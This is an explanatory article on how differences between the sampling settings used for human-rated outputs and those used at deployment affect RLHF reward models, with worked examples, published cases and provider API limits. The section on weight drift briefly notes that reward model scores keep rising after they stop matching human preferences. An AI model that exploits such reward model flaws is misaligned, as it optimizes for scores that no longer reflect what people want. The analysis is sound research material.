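# Matching the sampling settings of rated outputs to the settings used at deployment

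## Sampling settings and where they enter the training of a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training a language model on people's judgments of its outputs. Raters compare the language model's responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a score that predicts what the raters prefer. Developers then use those scores to train the language model further, or to pick the highest-scoring of several responses. The language model generates responses by random sampling, which the developer controls by choosing a temperature and a decoding rule, together known as the sampling settings. If raters judge responses sampled at different settings from those used for the responses users receive, the reward model learns from text that differs systematically from the text users read.

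### From scores to text

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score z_i, or logit, for every token i in its vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, set out what happens next. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T enters as a number that divides every score:

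p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The software draws one token from these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes scores for the next position. A different token at position 5 changes the scores at every later position, so one early difference can lead to very different responses to the same prompt.

At T=1 the formula gives the model's own probabilities. Any other temperature raises each of those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to one, because exp(z/T) equals exp(z) raised to the power 1/T. Temperatures below 1 shift probability towards the more likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 shift it towards the less likely ones. The formula is undefined at T=0 because it would divide by zero, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 usually switches to greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token.

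Truncation rules shorten the list of candidate tokens before one is drawn. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) proposed top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both rules set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep. The top-k list has a fixed length, but the top-p list is shorter when the model puts most of the probability on a few tokens and longer when the probability is more spread out. In that paper, the top-p list typically ranges from one to a thousand tokens.

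Unlike temperature, truncation can change a distribution's support, the set of outputs it can produce. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so every response remains possible at any positive temperature, however unlikely. Top-k, top-p and greedy decoding make many responses impossible.

For example, suppose that at some position the model has only three tokens to choose from, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature T=1.

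| Settings | First token | Second token | Third token | Third tokens in 100 such positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T=1.5 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.16 | about 16 |
| T=1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | about 10 |
| T=0.7 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.05 | about 5 |
| T=0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | about 2 |
| T=1, top-p 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy (T=0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At T=1 the first token is six times as likely as the third. At T=0.5 this ratio is raised to the power 1/T, which is 2, so it becomes 36. Top-p at 0.9 removes the third token because the probabilities of the first two add up to 0.9.

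These shifts look minor at a single position, but they add up over a response. If the third token begins a factual slip, a rater reading 100 such positions at T=1 sees about ten slips, while a user reading the same number at T=0.5 sees about two. About one response in nine has no slips at T=0.5, compared with about one in 38,000 at T=1. These figures treat the positions as independent and identical, which positions in real text are not. Real vocabularies also have far longer tails than the three-token example. *Before and After Temperature* (2026) measured how much probability an actual model shifts away from the tokens that made up the top 90% before temperature was applied. At T=1.5, about 13 percentage points moved to tokens outside that set, compared with about six in the three-token example.

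The order in which software applies temperature and top-p also matters, so two teams with the same settings can sample from different distributions. With T=1.5 and top-p 0.9, if the software applies temperature first, the first two tokens add up to only 0.84, so the third token stays on the list. If it truncates first, the third token is removed before temperature is applied. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, note that Hugging Face, vLLM and SGLang, three common software packages for running models, apply temperature first, while another, llama.cpp, truncates first by default.

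### From rated outputs to deployed outputs

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard sequence. The developer samples responses to a set of prompts from a language model, called the policy because it is treated as a distribution over responses to a prompt. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one, and the developer fits a reward model to their choices. The developer can then train the policy by reinforcement learning, in which the policy generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Alternatively, the developer can leave the weights unchanged and use best-of-n, which samples n responses and returns the one with the highest score. In either case, the developer then deploys the model.

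Most reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. Each response y to a prompt x has a score r(x, y), and the probability that a rater prefers response a to response b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u))

A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. To fit the reward model, the developer looks for the weights θ that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing the loss

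L(θ) = −E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_c) − r_θ(x, y_r) ) ]

where y_c is the response that the rater chose and y_r the one that the rater rejected. A pair in which the reward model puts the chosen response ahead by 1 adds 0.31 to the average. A pair in which it puts the chosen response behind by 1 adds 1.31.

The sampling settings enter the loss through the symbol E, which stands for an average over pairs. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) specifies that these pairs come from the policy that produced the rated responses. A mistake about a common kind of response therefore raises the loss much more than a mistake about a rare kind, and a mistake about responses the policy cannot produce does not raise it at all.

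In the three-token example, a pair gives the reward model information about the third token only if one response contains it more often than the other. Over 100 positions, the standard deviation of the difference in counts is about 4.2 at T=1 and 2.1 at T=0.5. With top-p at 0.9, the difference is always zero, so the ratings provide no information about the third token, however many are collected.

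Developers choose sampling settings at four places in this sequence:

- **Rated outputs.** The settings help fix the rating distribution, which is the distribution of the outputs that raters judged.
- **Reinforcement-learning rollouts.** Rollouts are the responses that the policy writes during training for the reward model to score. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) spells out the effect of temperature here. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities at temperature T, so rollouts follow the model's own distribution only when T=1.
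- **Best-of-n candidates.** The reward model can only choose among the candidates it receives, and the settings decide how much those candidates differ.
- **Deployed outputs.** The settings, together with any selection step such as best-of-n, fix the deployment distribution, which is the distribution of the outputs that users receive.

The method does not require these choices to match, and developers have sensible reasons at each stage to make them differently. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, used T=1 throughout but lowered top-p from 0.95 in rollouts to 0.7 in validation runs to reduce the variance of the results. In the three-token example, these settings would keep the third token in rollouts and exclude it from validation runs. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) drew its reference responses at T=1 without truncation and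 its evaluation responses at T=0.6 or 0.7 with top-p 0.9. Neither comparison involves human raters or paying users, but both show that settings can easily differ within one project.

### Weight drift and the judge's own temperature

A settings mismatch is a difference between the rating and deployment distributions that comes from sampling settings. Much of the literature on unreliable reward models instead concerns drift in the policy's weights. Ackermann and colleagues explain that as reinforcement learning proceeds, the policy's responses stop resembling the ones the reward model was trained on. The reward model becomes inaccurate, and its scores keep rising after they stop matching human preferences.

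Drift can happen with every sampling setting held fixed, and a settings mismatch can happen with the weights frozen, as when developers collect ratings at T=1 and serve the same model at T=0.5. Both change the distribution of responses that the reward model has to score, so findings about drift bear on settings, but only by inference. Remedies for drift do not automatically work for a settings mismatch. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used a penalty to keep their trained policy close to its starting point, but that penalty acts during training and does not prevent a mismatch caused by changing the temperature at deployment. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, complained more broadly that developers fit the reward model to a closed distribution of preference data that does not match the end users, a complaint that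 covers both problems.

When an AI judge stands in for human raters, its temperature can be confused with that of the model whose responses it rates. The judge is a language model that reads two responses and samples a verdict, so it has a temperature of its own. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, held the responses fixed on 29 tasks and repeated each comparison 50 times at a judge temperature of 1 and 10 times at 0. At T=1, about 13% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 14% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from that judge's own majority verdict. At T=0, the shares fell to 3% and 8%. Earlier studies reviewed in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found a similar pattern, with judges repeating the same verdict more than 95% of the time at T=0 and as little as 70% of the time at T=1. Setting the judge temperature to 0, which Lambert lists as a common trick, makes the labels less noisy, but it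 doesn't change the responses being judged, so it cannot fix a mismatch between their sampling settings and those used at deployment.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) varied the temperature at which a model wrote the responses, which is the temperature that matters here. A small GPT-2 model answered 100 questions at a low, a medium and a high temperature, and nine people and two AI judges scored all 300 answers. The correlation between LLaMA-3-8B's scores and the human scores was 0.17 at the low temperature, 0.37 at the medium and 0.26 at the high. For the other judge, Qwen2.5-7B, the correlations were 0.31, 0.44 and 0.18.

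Both judges agreed most with people at the medium temperature, which suggests that a judge's accuracy can depend on how the responses were sampled. The evidence is thin, though, because a correlation from 100 answers has a standard error of about 0.1, and the average size of the judges' errors followed a different pattern, falling steadily as the temperature rose. The judges followed a written rubric and had not been trained on ratings collected at any particular temperature, so the experiment bears on reward models only indirectly.

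### Colder and hotter than the ratings

Deployment can be colder than the ratings, meaning it uses a lower temperature or a tighter truncation rule, or it can be hotter. Every response a colder deployment can produce was also possible among the rated ones, but it may have been too improbable for raters to see. In the three-token example, greedy decoding over 100 positions always returns the response made up entirely of first tokens. At T=1 that response has a probability of 0.6^100, or about 6.5 × 10^-23, so no rater will ever see it. Very likely text can also have faults of its own. When Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 search for the most probable continuation of a passage, it produced repetitive loops, while unrestricted sampling from the same model gave incoherent text. Newer models may loop less, but raters who read only samples at T=1 have few chances to penalize whatever faults remain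 in the most probable text.

Deploying a model at a higher temperature than the one used for the rated outputs introduces tokens that raters seldom or never saw, and how many depends heavily on the decoding rule. Roush and colleagues counted the tokens that top-p 0.9 allows when the software applies temperature first. The median was 2 per position at T=1 and about 90,000 at T=2. At T=1, coding agents built on Qwen3.5-9B fixed between 33% and 37% of 100 software issues, whichever rule they used. At T=2, agents using top-p fixed none because their commands became garbled within a few turns, while agents using a rule whose set of allowed tokens does not grow with temperature fixed 51%.

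If deployment uses a lower temperature than the rated outputs did, a reward model may not be able to rank highly probable responses that are much more alike than the pairs it was trained on. If deployment uses a higher temperature, the reward model may fail to give low scores to errors that were rare or absent in the ratings.

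## What published systems did when collecting ratings and deploying

OpenAI's 2020 project on summarizing Reddit posts is an early, well-documented case of a settings mismatch. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on ratings of summaries sampled well above T=0, then used greedy decoding for the final evaluation. Later research projects made similar switches. By contrast, since 2025 Anthropic and Google have removed most of their customers' control over sampling settings.

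### Rated summaries and greedy evaluation at OpenAI

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarize a post in fewer than 48 tokens. They first made a supervised model by fine-tuning a language model on summaries that people had written of their own posts. They then repeated the usual RLHF steps in rounds, with paid labelers as the raters. In each round they sampled summaries from whatever models they had and trained the reward model on all the labels collected so far. Summaries from the resulting policy could go into later batches. They had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose what seemed best at the time.

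The rated summaries therefore came from a very mixed set of sources. The team trained the final reward models on about 65,000 comparisons. About 44% of these included a human-written summary, which has no sampling settings. About 23% included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and about 18% included a best-of-n pick, chosen from between 8 and 512 candidates sampled from a supervised model at T=0.7. The paper describes some other samples as "high-temperature" without giving the temperature, which may also have been 0.7.

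The team tested a range of temperature and top-p settings before the final human evaluations. Very low temperatures did better than moderate temperatures and top-p sampling, but the test was too small to show which of the latter two was better. The team then used T=0 for every model in the final evaluations. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size.

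A reward model trained on warmer samples can therefore still produce a policy whose greedy output people like. The study is direct evidence that a mismatch occurred, but it doesn't show how much, if at all, the mismatch hurt the policy, because it had no second reward model trained on colder summaries to compare with.

The ranking of two models can also depend on the temperature at which they are compared. On ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary, the human-feedback models scored slightly below the supervised ones at T=0 and above them at higher temperatures. For the supervised models, lowering the temperature changed the ROUGE score more than increasing the model's size did. ROUGE is a poor guide to what people prefer, however. Its scores matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on supervised samples and about 50% of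 the time, the same as guessing, on samples from the human-feedback models.

Low-temperature sampling may have suited the supervised models because it favours probable tokens, which would have moved summaries slightly towards what labelers liked. In 59% of the paper's comparisons between two summaries from the 1.3B supervised model at T=0.7, labelers chose the one to which that model gave the higher probability. For samples from the 6.7B human-feedback policy, labelers chose the summary that was more probable under the 6.7B supervised model only 47% of the time, so there is no sign of the same benefit. Length confounds both figures, because the more probable summary was usually shorter and labelers slightly preferred longer ones.

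Greedy decoding also makes it harder to collect ratings at the deployment settings. Given the same post, a model that decodes greedily writes the same summary every time, so raters have nothing to compare. About 41% of the comparisons behind the final reward models were between two summaries from the same source, which would be impossible at T=0. A developer who plans to deploy at T=0 has to get the second response from another model, a human writer or the same model at a higher temperature, for example. In the final evaluation, Stiennon and colleagues used the human-written summaries.

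### How often raters and the reward model agreed

Some of the rated pairs were much harder to judge than others. Two researchers judging the same pair agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries were high-temperature samples from one policy trained by reinforcement learning. They agreed about 80% of the time when a high-temperature sample from a supervised model was compared with the human-written summary. Both kinds of pair contain high-temperature samples, so temperature alone cannot explain the gap. A more likely reason is that two summaries from one trained policy resemble each other more than a model's summary resembles a person's.

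Labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time on the training comparisons and 73% of the time in the final evaluation, where the models generated summaries at T=0. These greedy summaries were therefore no harder to judge than the mix of summaries in the training data, at least when labelers compared them with human-written ones.

The team also measured how often the reward models agreed with labelers. Each row of the table below covers pairs from a single model, all sampled at T=0.7. Standard errors follow the ± sign.

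| Source of both summaries | Labelers with each other | 6.7B reward model with labelers | 1.3B reward model with labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% ± 1.7 | 70.8% ± 1.8 | 65.8% ± 2.0 |
| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% ± 2.6 | 69.7% ± 1.1 | 67.5% ± 1.1 |
| 6.7B policy trained on human feedback | 60.4% ± 5.9 | 62.3% ± 2.1 | 57.4% ± 2.0 |

Between the two 6.7B models, the larger reward model's agreement with labelers fell by 7.4 percentage points, about three standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The labelers' agreement with each other fell by about 10 points, though that figure is much less certain. If people disagree more about which summary is better, even a perfect reward model will agree with them less often.

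A rough calculation separates the two effects. Suppose that each pair has a better summary, that every labeler independently picks it with probability q, and that the reward model picks it with probability p. Then:

- two labelers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)²
- the reward model and a labeler agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The measured rates give q = 0.82 and p = 0.81 for the 6.7B supervised model, and q = 0.73 and p = 0.77 for the trained policy. On these assumptions, the reward model's own accuracy fell by about 4 points, roughly half the drop in the raw figures. This estimate is imprecise, because changing the labelers' agreement on the trained policy's samples by up to one standard error in either direction gives a p between 0.72 and 0.91. The reward model's agreement with the majority vote of three or more labelers also fell, from 78% to 75%, with standard errors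 of about 10 points.

These figures concern weight drift rather than a settings mismatch, since the temperature was 0.7 throughout and only the model that wrote the summaries changed. Stiennon and colleagues did not report how well the reward model ranked summaries sampled at one temperature against summaries sampled at another, so we cannot calculate from the table how much accuracy was lost by moving from 0.7 to 0. But if the pairs were harder to rank because their summaries were more alike, a lower temperature would probably make pairs harder to rank too, since it also makes samples more alike.

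### Training and testing at different temperatures in later research

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) made a similar switch in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* and explained why. They studied how to choose which pairs of responses to have rated when ratings are expensive. In each round, the current model wrote pairs of responses, and a selection rule picked 128 of the pairs. GPT-4 then chose the better response in each, and the team retrained the model on all the choices so far.

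They trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO still contains a reward, but an implicit one:

r̂(x, y) = β log( p_θ(y|x) / p_θ0(y|x) )

Here p_θ is the model in training, p_θ0 is the model before training, and β sets how strongly training keeps the first close to the second. A response has a high implicit reward if training has made it more probable. As with an ordinary reward model, the preferences directly cover only the responses that the judge saw.

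Those responses were sampled at T=0.7, but the team used T=0.25 for testing, "to encourage lower variance". In the earlier three-token example, this change reduces the frequency of the least likely token from about five in 100 positions to about one in 1,400. GPT-4 ran at T=0.05 as the judge.

The trained models did well at T=0.25. When the task was to complete film reviews positively, GPT-4 preferred their reviews to the starting model's 88% to 92% of the time, depending on the selection rule, after 768 preference labels. On Reddit summaries, it preferred their output to the human-written summaries 56% to 60% of the time after 512 labels. The temperature change was the same for every selection rule, so the comparison between rules is fair at T=0.25. The win rates don't measure quality at T=0.7, and no model in the experiment was trained on pairs sampled at T=0.25.

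The table below puts these two projects next to two from the previous section in which no human raters were involved.

| Work | Outputs used for ratings or training | Outputs used for evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human-written summaries, high-temperature samples and best-of-n picks drawn at T=0.7 | T=0 |
| Muldrew and colleagues | T=0.7 | T=0.25 |
| *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* | T=1, no truncation | T=0.6 or 0.7, top-p 0.9 |
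| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | T=1, top-p 0.95 | T=1, top-p 0.7 |

All four projects sampled at a lower temperature or with tighter truncation in evaluation than in training. This is sensible because training benefits from varied responses and evaluation benefits from steady results. Raters comparing two identical responses, for example, provide no information about which kind of response is better. But four projects are too few to show what is common practice, and research evaluations only approximate deployment, where a company may weigh variety, cost and reliability differently.

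### Providers that fix the sampling settings

Most businesses that build on Claude or Gemini send prompts to the provider through an application programming interface (API) and never handle the model's weights. For years, each request could also specify a temperature, a top-p and a top-k, so customers helped determine the deployment distribution.

Anthropic gradually restricted customers' choice of sampling settings. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, released in autumn 2025, it told customers to set either temperature or top-p, but not both. A request with T=0.7 and top-p 0.9, which Claude Sonnet 3.7 had accepted, now failed. With Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026, the API began rejecting non-default values of temperature, top-p or top-k, and Anthropic kept this rule for Claude Opus 5.

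AWS's *Claude Fable 5*, a page for customers who use that model through Amazon's cloud service, lists the permitted sampling settings. Temperature must be 1.0 or unset, top-p must be at least 0.99 and below 1 or unset, and top-k is not available. These limits keep sampling close to the model's own probabilities but still allow slight truncation. Top-p at 0.99 can remove up to 1% of the probability at each position. If it removed the full 1% every time, more than 99% of untruncated 500-token responses would contain at least one token that the rule excludes. Real models often put more than 99% of the probability on one token, and the rule then removes less than 1%, but it can still affect many long responses.

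Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells customers to leave out all three parameters for Claude Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026.

For Gemini 3, Google advised developers to keep the temperature at 1.0 and warned that lower values could make the model loop. With Gemini 3.6 Flash, in July 2026, it stopped applying customers' values for temperature, top-p and top-k. Google lists these settings as deprecated for that model and for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The API accepts requests that contain them but ignores the values, and future generations of Gemini will return an error. Customers who want more predictable output can instead write explicit rules into the system instruction, the standing instructions that accompany every prompt.

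| Model | What a customer can set | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 | Temperature or top-p | Setting both returns an error |
| Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 | Default values only | Other values return an error |
| Claude Fable 5 through AWS | Temperature 1.0; top-p from 0.99 to just below 1 | Other values are not permitted |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Nothing; omit all three parameters | Some values return an error |
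| Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | Nothing; remove all three parameters | The API ignores them |

Fixed settings make it easier for a provider to match ratings to deployment, because it can draw the rated outputs at the same settings customers use. If customers can choose any temperature from 0 upwards, no single set of rated outputs can match them all, and the provider has to guess which settings matter most. Outsiders can't tell from a fixed setting alone whether Anthropic or Google draws its rated outputs at that setting. Google's page gives no reason for the change, and neither that page nor Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.2 describes the outputs that raters judged.

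For customers, the same rules can make matching harder. Suppose a company collected ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 responses at T=0.3 and trained its own reward model on them. If it moves to a newer Claude model, it can no longer sample at T=0.3, so both the weights and the settings change. In a forum thread titled *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, a developer asked how to replace T=0 in applications that needed nearly repeatable output. According to Google's list of changes, Gemini 3 models do not support the parameter that requested several candidate responses at once, so a customer using best-of-n has to send the prompt several times.

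### Effort levels as a remaining source of mismatch

Customers can still influence how much current models reason before they answer. Anthropic calls this setting "effort" and offers five levels, from low to max. Google offers thinking levels, which default to medium for Gemini 3.6 Flash and minimal for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Effort changes the deployment distribution, although it isn't a sampling setting like temperature or a decoding rule. If raters saw only high-effort responses and a customer runs the model at low effort to save money, the reward model will have been trained on responses unlike those the customer's users receive.

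Defaults can shift this distribution without anyone choosing to change it. Claude Opus 5.5 runs at medium effort unless the customer specifies otherwise, and Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high. A customer who switches between them without setting the effort gets a different level, and Anthropic notes that the change shows up only in cost, speed and results. Anthropic also changed the number of tokens each level corresponds to between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5, and advises customers to test the levels again instead of keeping an old choice.

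On Opus 5, lowering the effort reduces the hidden reasoning but does not reliably shorten the visible answer. A rater could therefore compare a low-effort response with a high-effort one of similar length and have no obvious clue that the settings differed. Ratings collected at one effort level may still transfer well to another, but the providers' documents don't report any measurements of this.

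### Requested settings and applied settings

A log of API requests can show sampling settings that the model didn't use. If a customer requests T=0.2 from Claude Opus 4.7 through Anthropic's own API, the request fails, so the customer notices. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, ignores the three sampling parameters for the same model. The customer gets a normal response generated at Anthropic's settings, but the log shows T=0.2. The log can be wrong in the same way for Gemini 3.6 Flash even without an intermediary, because Google's API also ignores the values.

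Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter also ignored one of the two parameters for setting the effort level of Claude 4.6 and newer models. A researcher who used that parameter before then to collect "low-effort" and "high-effort" responses for rating may have got both at the same effort. Anyone who reuses ratings from 2026 should therefore check how the API handled each parameter on the day of collection, as well as what the request contained.

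Published ratings often omit the settings used to generate the rated outputs. Google reports, for instance, that human evaluators preferred the visual layout and styling of earlier models to those of Gemini 3.6 Flash. It does not give the thinking levels used for the designs, so readers cannot tell whether the preference would hold for customers who use a different level.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and choose its sampling settings. The developer can recommend a temperature but cannot enforce it. Roush and colleagues could run the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B at T=2, which a customer of Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 3.6 Flash cannot do. Users also choose the software, which determines whether temperature is applied before or after truncation. A developer who collects ratings before releasing the weights cannot know which settings users will choose. Only whoever deploys the model can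 match its settings to those used for the rated outputs, and only if the developer publishes those settings.

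## Why a reward model depends on the outputs it was trained on

The harm from a settings mismatch depends largely on whether the reward model can represent the raters' preferences. If it can represent them exactly, the settings of the rated outputs affect only how many ratings it needs. If it can't, it will get some comparisons wrong however many ratings the developer collects, and the distribution of rated outputs determines which ones. The theory covers changes in the distribution of outputs in general, so applying it to temperature and top-p specifically is an inference.

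### When settings affect only the speed of learning

Covariate shift occurs when the frequency of a model's inputs differs between training and use, but the right answer for each input stays the same. For a reward model, the inputs are pairs of responses and the answers are the raters' choices. A mismatch in sampling settings is a covariate shift as long as raters would judge a given pair the same way whichever settings produced it.

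Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, studied models that are well specified, meaning that some choice of weights reproduces the true probabilities exactly. Developers usually fit reward models by maximum likelihood, which takes no account of the deployment distribution. For well-specified models, Ge and colleagues proved that no other method does better by more than a constant factor. With n ratings and d weights, the extra loss on deployed outputs is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, at most proportional to

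Tr( I_deployed · I_rated⁻¹ ) · log(d/δ) / n

Each I is a Fisher information matrix, which measures how much information a typical comparison gives about the weights. The trace, Tr, is large when deployment depends on weights that the rated outputs give little information about. The extra loss still goes to zero as n grows if the rated outputs give some information about every weight.

In the three-token example, suppose a reward model has a single weight, a small penalty for each use of the third token in a 100-token response. The information in a comparison is then roughly proportional to the variance of the difference between the two responses' third-token counts, which is 18 at T=1 and about 4.3 at T=0.5. A developer who deploys at T=1 therefore needs about 4.2 times as many ratings if the rated outputs are sampled at T=0.5 instead of T=1. Sampling the rated outputs at T=1 also reduces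 the ratings needed for deployment at T=0.5, to about a quarter as many, so the mismatch helps in that case.

A large reward model can still be misspecified, although Ge and colleagues argue that modern models are so large that they are approximately well specified. A larger network can give each response whatever score fits best, but the Bradley-Terry formula computes the probability that one response is preferred to another from the difference between their scores, and some patterns of preference don't match any set of scores.

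### Three responses that no set of scores can fit

Suppose raters compare two good responses, A and B, and a garbled one, C. They prefer B to A 55% of the time, A to C 99% of the time, and B to C 80% of the time. This could happen if C is a garbled copy of A and a fifth of the raters dislike B's approach so much that they prefer the garbled copy.

No Bradley-Terry scores reproduce all three figures. A 55% preference for B over A puts B ahead of A by 0.20, and a 99% preference for A over C puts A ahead of C by 4.60. B must then lead C by 4.80, so raters should prefer B to C 99.2% of the time. They prefer it only 80% of the time, so the fit has to split the error among the three pairs. If the rate were 99.2%, the scores would fit perfectly and B would lead A by 0.20 however often C appeared.

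How it does so depends on how often each pair occurs. Suppose the developer draws both responses in each pair independently, A and B are equally common, and the number of ratings is unlimited. The table gives the best fit for two different proportions of garbled text.

| | Raters | Fit with C at 5% of outputs | Fit with C at 40% of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| B preferred to A | 55% | 54% | 44% |
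| A preferred to C | 99% | 89% | 91% |
| B preferred to C | 80% | 90% | 88% |
| B's score minus A's | no exact fit | +0.16 | −0.25 |

With C at 5%, B leads A by about 0.16. With C at 40%, A leads B by about 0.25. Having more garbled text among the rated outputs has reversed the ranking of A and B, even though both responses and the raters' opinions of them are unchanged.

An ordinary change in temperature could change the share of garbled text this much. Suppose that at each of 100 positions the model samples either a sensible token or one that derails the response, and that the derailing token has a probability of 0.5% at T=1. About 39% of responses are then garbled at T=1 and about 5% at T=0.7. If the developer collects ratings at T=1 and deploys at T=0.7, most of the responses users see are A or B, and the reward model ranks those two in the wrong order.

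### Why the best fit moves

Ackermann and colleagues make the general argument for drift in the policy's weights, but it needs only two different distributions. Let θ° be the weights with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the rating distribution, and θ* the weights with the lowest expected loss on pairs from the deployment distribution. By definition,

L_deployed(θ°) ≥ L_deployed(θ*)

More ratings bring the reward model closer to θ°, which is the wrong target. Ackermann and colleagues describe this problem as covariate shift under misspecification. They assume that the reward model generally cannot represent the raters' true reward function exactly.

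In the example, each fit has the lower average loss on the mix it was made on. With C at 5%, the loss averaged over pairs of different responses is 0.628 for the 5% fit and 0.646 for the 40% fit. With C at 40%, it is 0.438 for the 5% fit and 0.431 for the 40% fit. These differences are small, so a developer watching only the average loss could easily miss that the ranking of the two good responses had reversed.

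The inequality still holds if the two sets of weights are equally good. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves a stronger result. If the best Bradley-Terry fit to pairs drawn from a distribution π gets the raters' preference wrong for at least one pair, then some other distribution, π′, can produce exactly the same set of responses as π but leads to a different reward model.

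The proof starts from the fact that the best fit correctly predicts the average win rate of every response π can produce, which is the probability that raters prefer that response to one drawn at random from π. The fit may still be wrong about every individual pair, as long as the errors cancel. With C at 5%, for example, the fit slightly underestimates how often B beats A and greatly overestimates how often B beats C. Because C is rare, these errors cancel, and B's predicted average win rate is the correct 53.9% (counting a comparison of B with itself as half a win).

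The proof then builds π′ by halving the probability of every response except one member of a misjudged pair. That response receives the freed probability. The errors no longer cancel, so the old scores cannot be the best fit to π′. The same happens when C rises to 40%. The old scores predict an average win rate of 67.3% for B, but the raters' true rate is 63.5%.

The theorem guarantees only that some such π′ exists. It doesn't imply that lowering T from 1 to 0.7 will change the scores much, or that any change in scores will reverse a ranking.

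### Scores as average win rates

A related result shows when a ranking reverses. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work that treats raters as voters and responses as candidates. If each response can have its own score and comparisons are unlimited, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the sampled responses, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. This result follows from the property that Munos and colleagues used, because a higher score always means a higher predicted average win rate.

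In the example, B does 5 percentage points better than A against either good response and 19 points worse against C. If C makes up a share c of the outputs, B's average win rate minus A's is

0.05(1 − c) − 0.19c = 0.05 − 0.24c

The ranking flips when c passes about 21%, and the relative frequency of A and B doesn't matter.

A reward model's score therefore reflects how well a response compares with the typical rated output. At a high temperature the typical output is poor, so a high score mostly means that the response reliably beats poor text. That may have little to do with whether raters prefer it to another good response. Halpern and colleagues mention a standard criticism of the Borda count, that it can favour bland candidates that most voters find acceptable over distinctive ones that some love and others hate.

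Some developers collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that the fit then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. That would prevent this reversal, because majorities prefer B to A and B to C, so B comes first whatever the share of garbled text. But this method also discards the difference between a 55% preference and a 99% one. And if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking is consistent with all three preferences, so the sampling frequencies matter again.

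### Lopsided comparisons, shared weights and near-duplicates

In practice, raters rarely compare the same two responses many times. Each response may appear in only one pair, so the reward model must infer much of the ranking indirectly. Under Bradley-Terry, the odds that raters prefer A to B are the odds for A over C multiplied by the odds for C over B. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) shows that small changes in a preference probability near 0 or 1 can greatly change the result. If C beats B 2% of the time and A beats C 99.99% of the time, A should beat B about 99.5% of the time. If A instead beats C 98.01% of the time, A should beat B only about half the time.

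Comparisons with garbled text are often this lopsided. In the three-response example, if the reward model learned that A beats C 98% of the time instead of 99%, A's implied lead over C would shrink by 0.70, more than three times the 0.20 gap between A and B when raters compare them directly. A small error about garbled text can therefore outweigh a real difference between good responses if the reward model has few direct comparisons between those responses to correct it.

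Real reward models also use one set of weights for all responses, so they cannot adjust each score separately. According to Halpern and colleagues, a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of text features can rank one response above another that every rater prefers. Training prioritises distinctions that many comparisons involve or that have a large effect on the loss. If the rated outputs were sampled at a high temperature, many comparisons will be between fluent and broken text, and the model may learn subtler distinctions less well.

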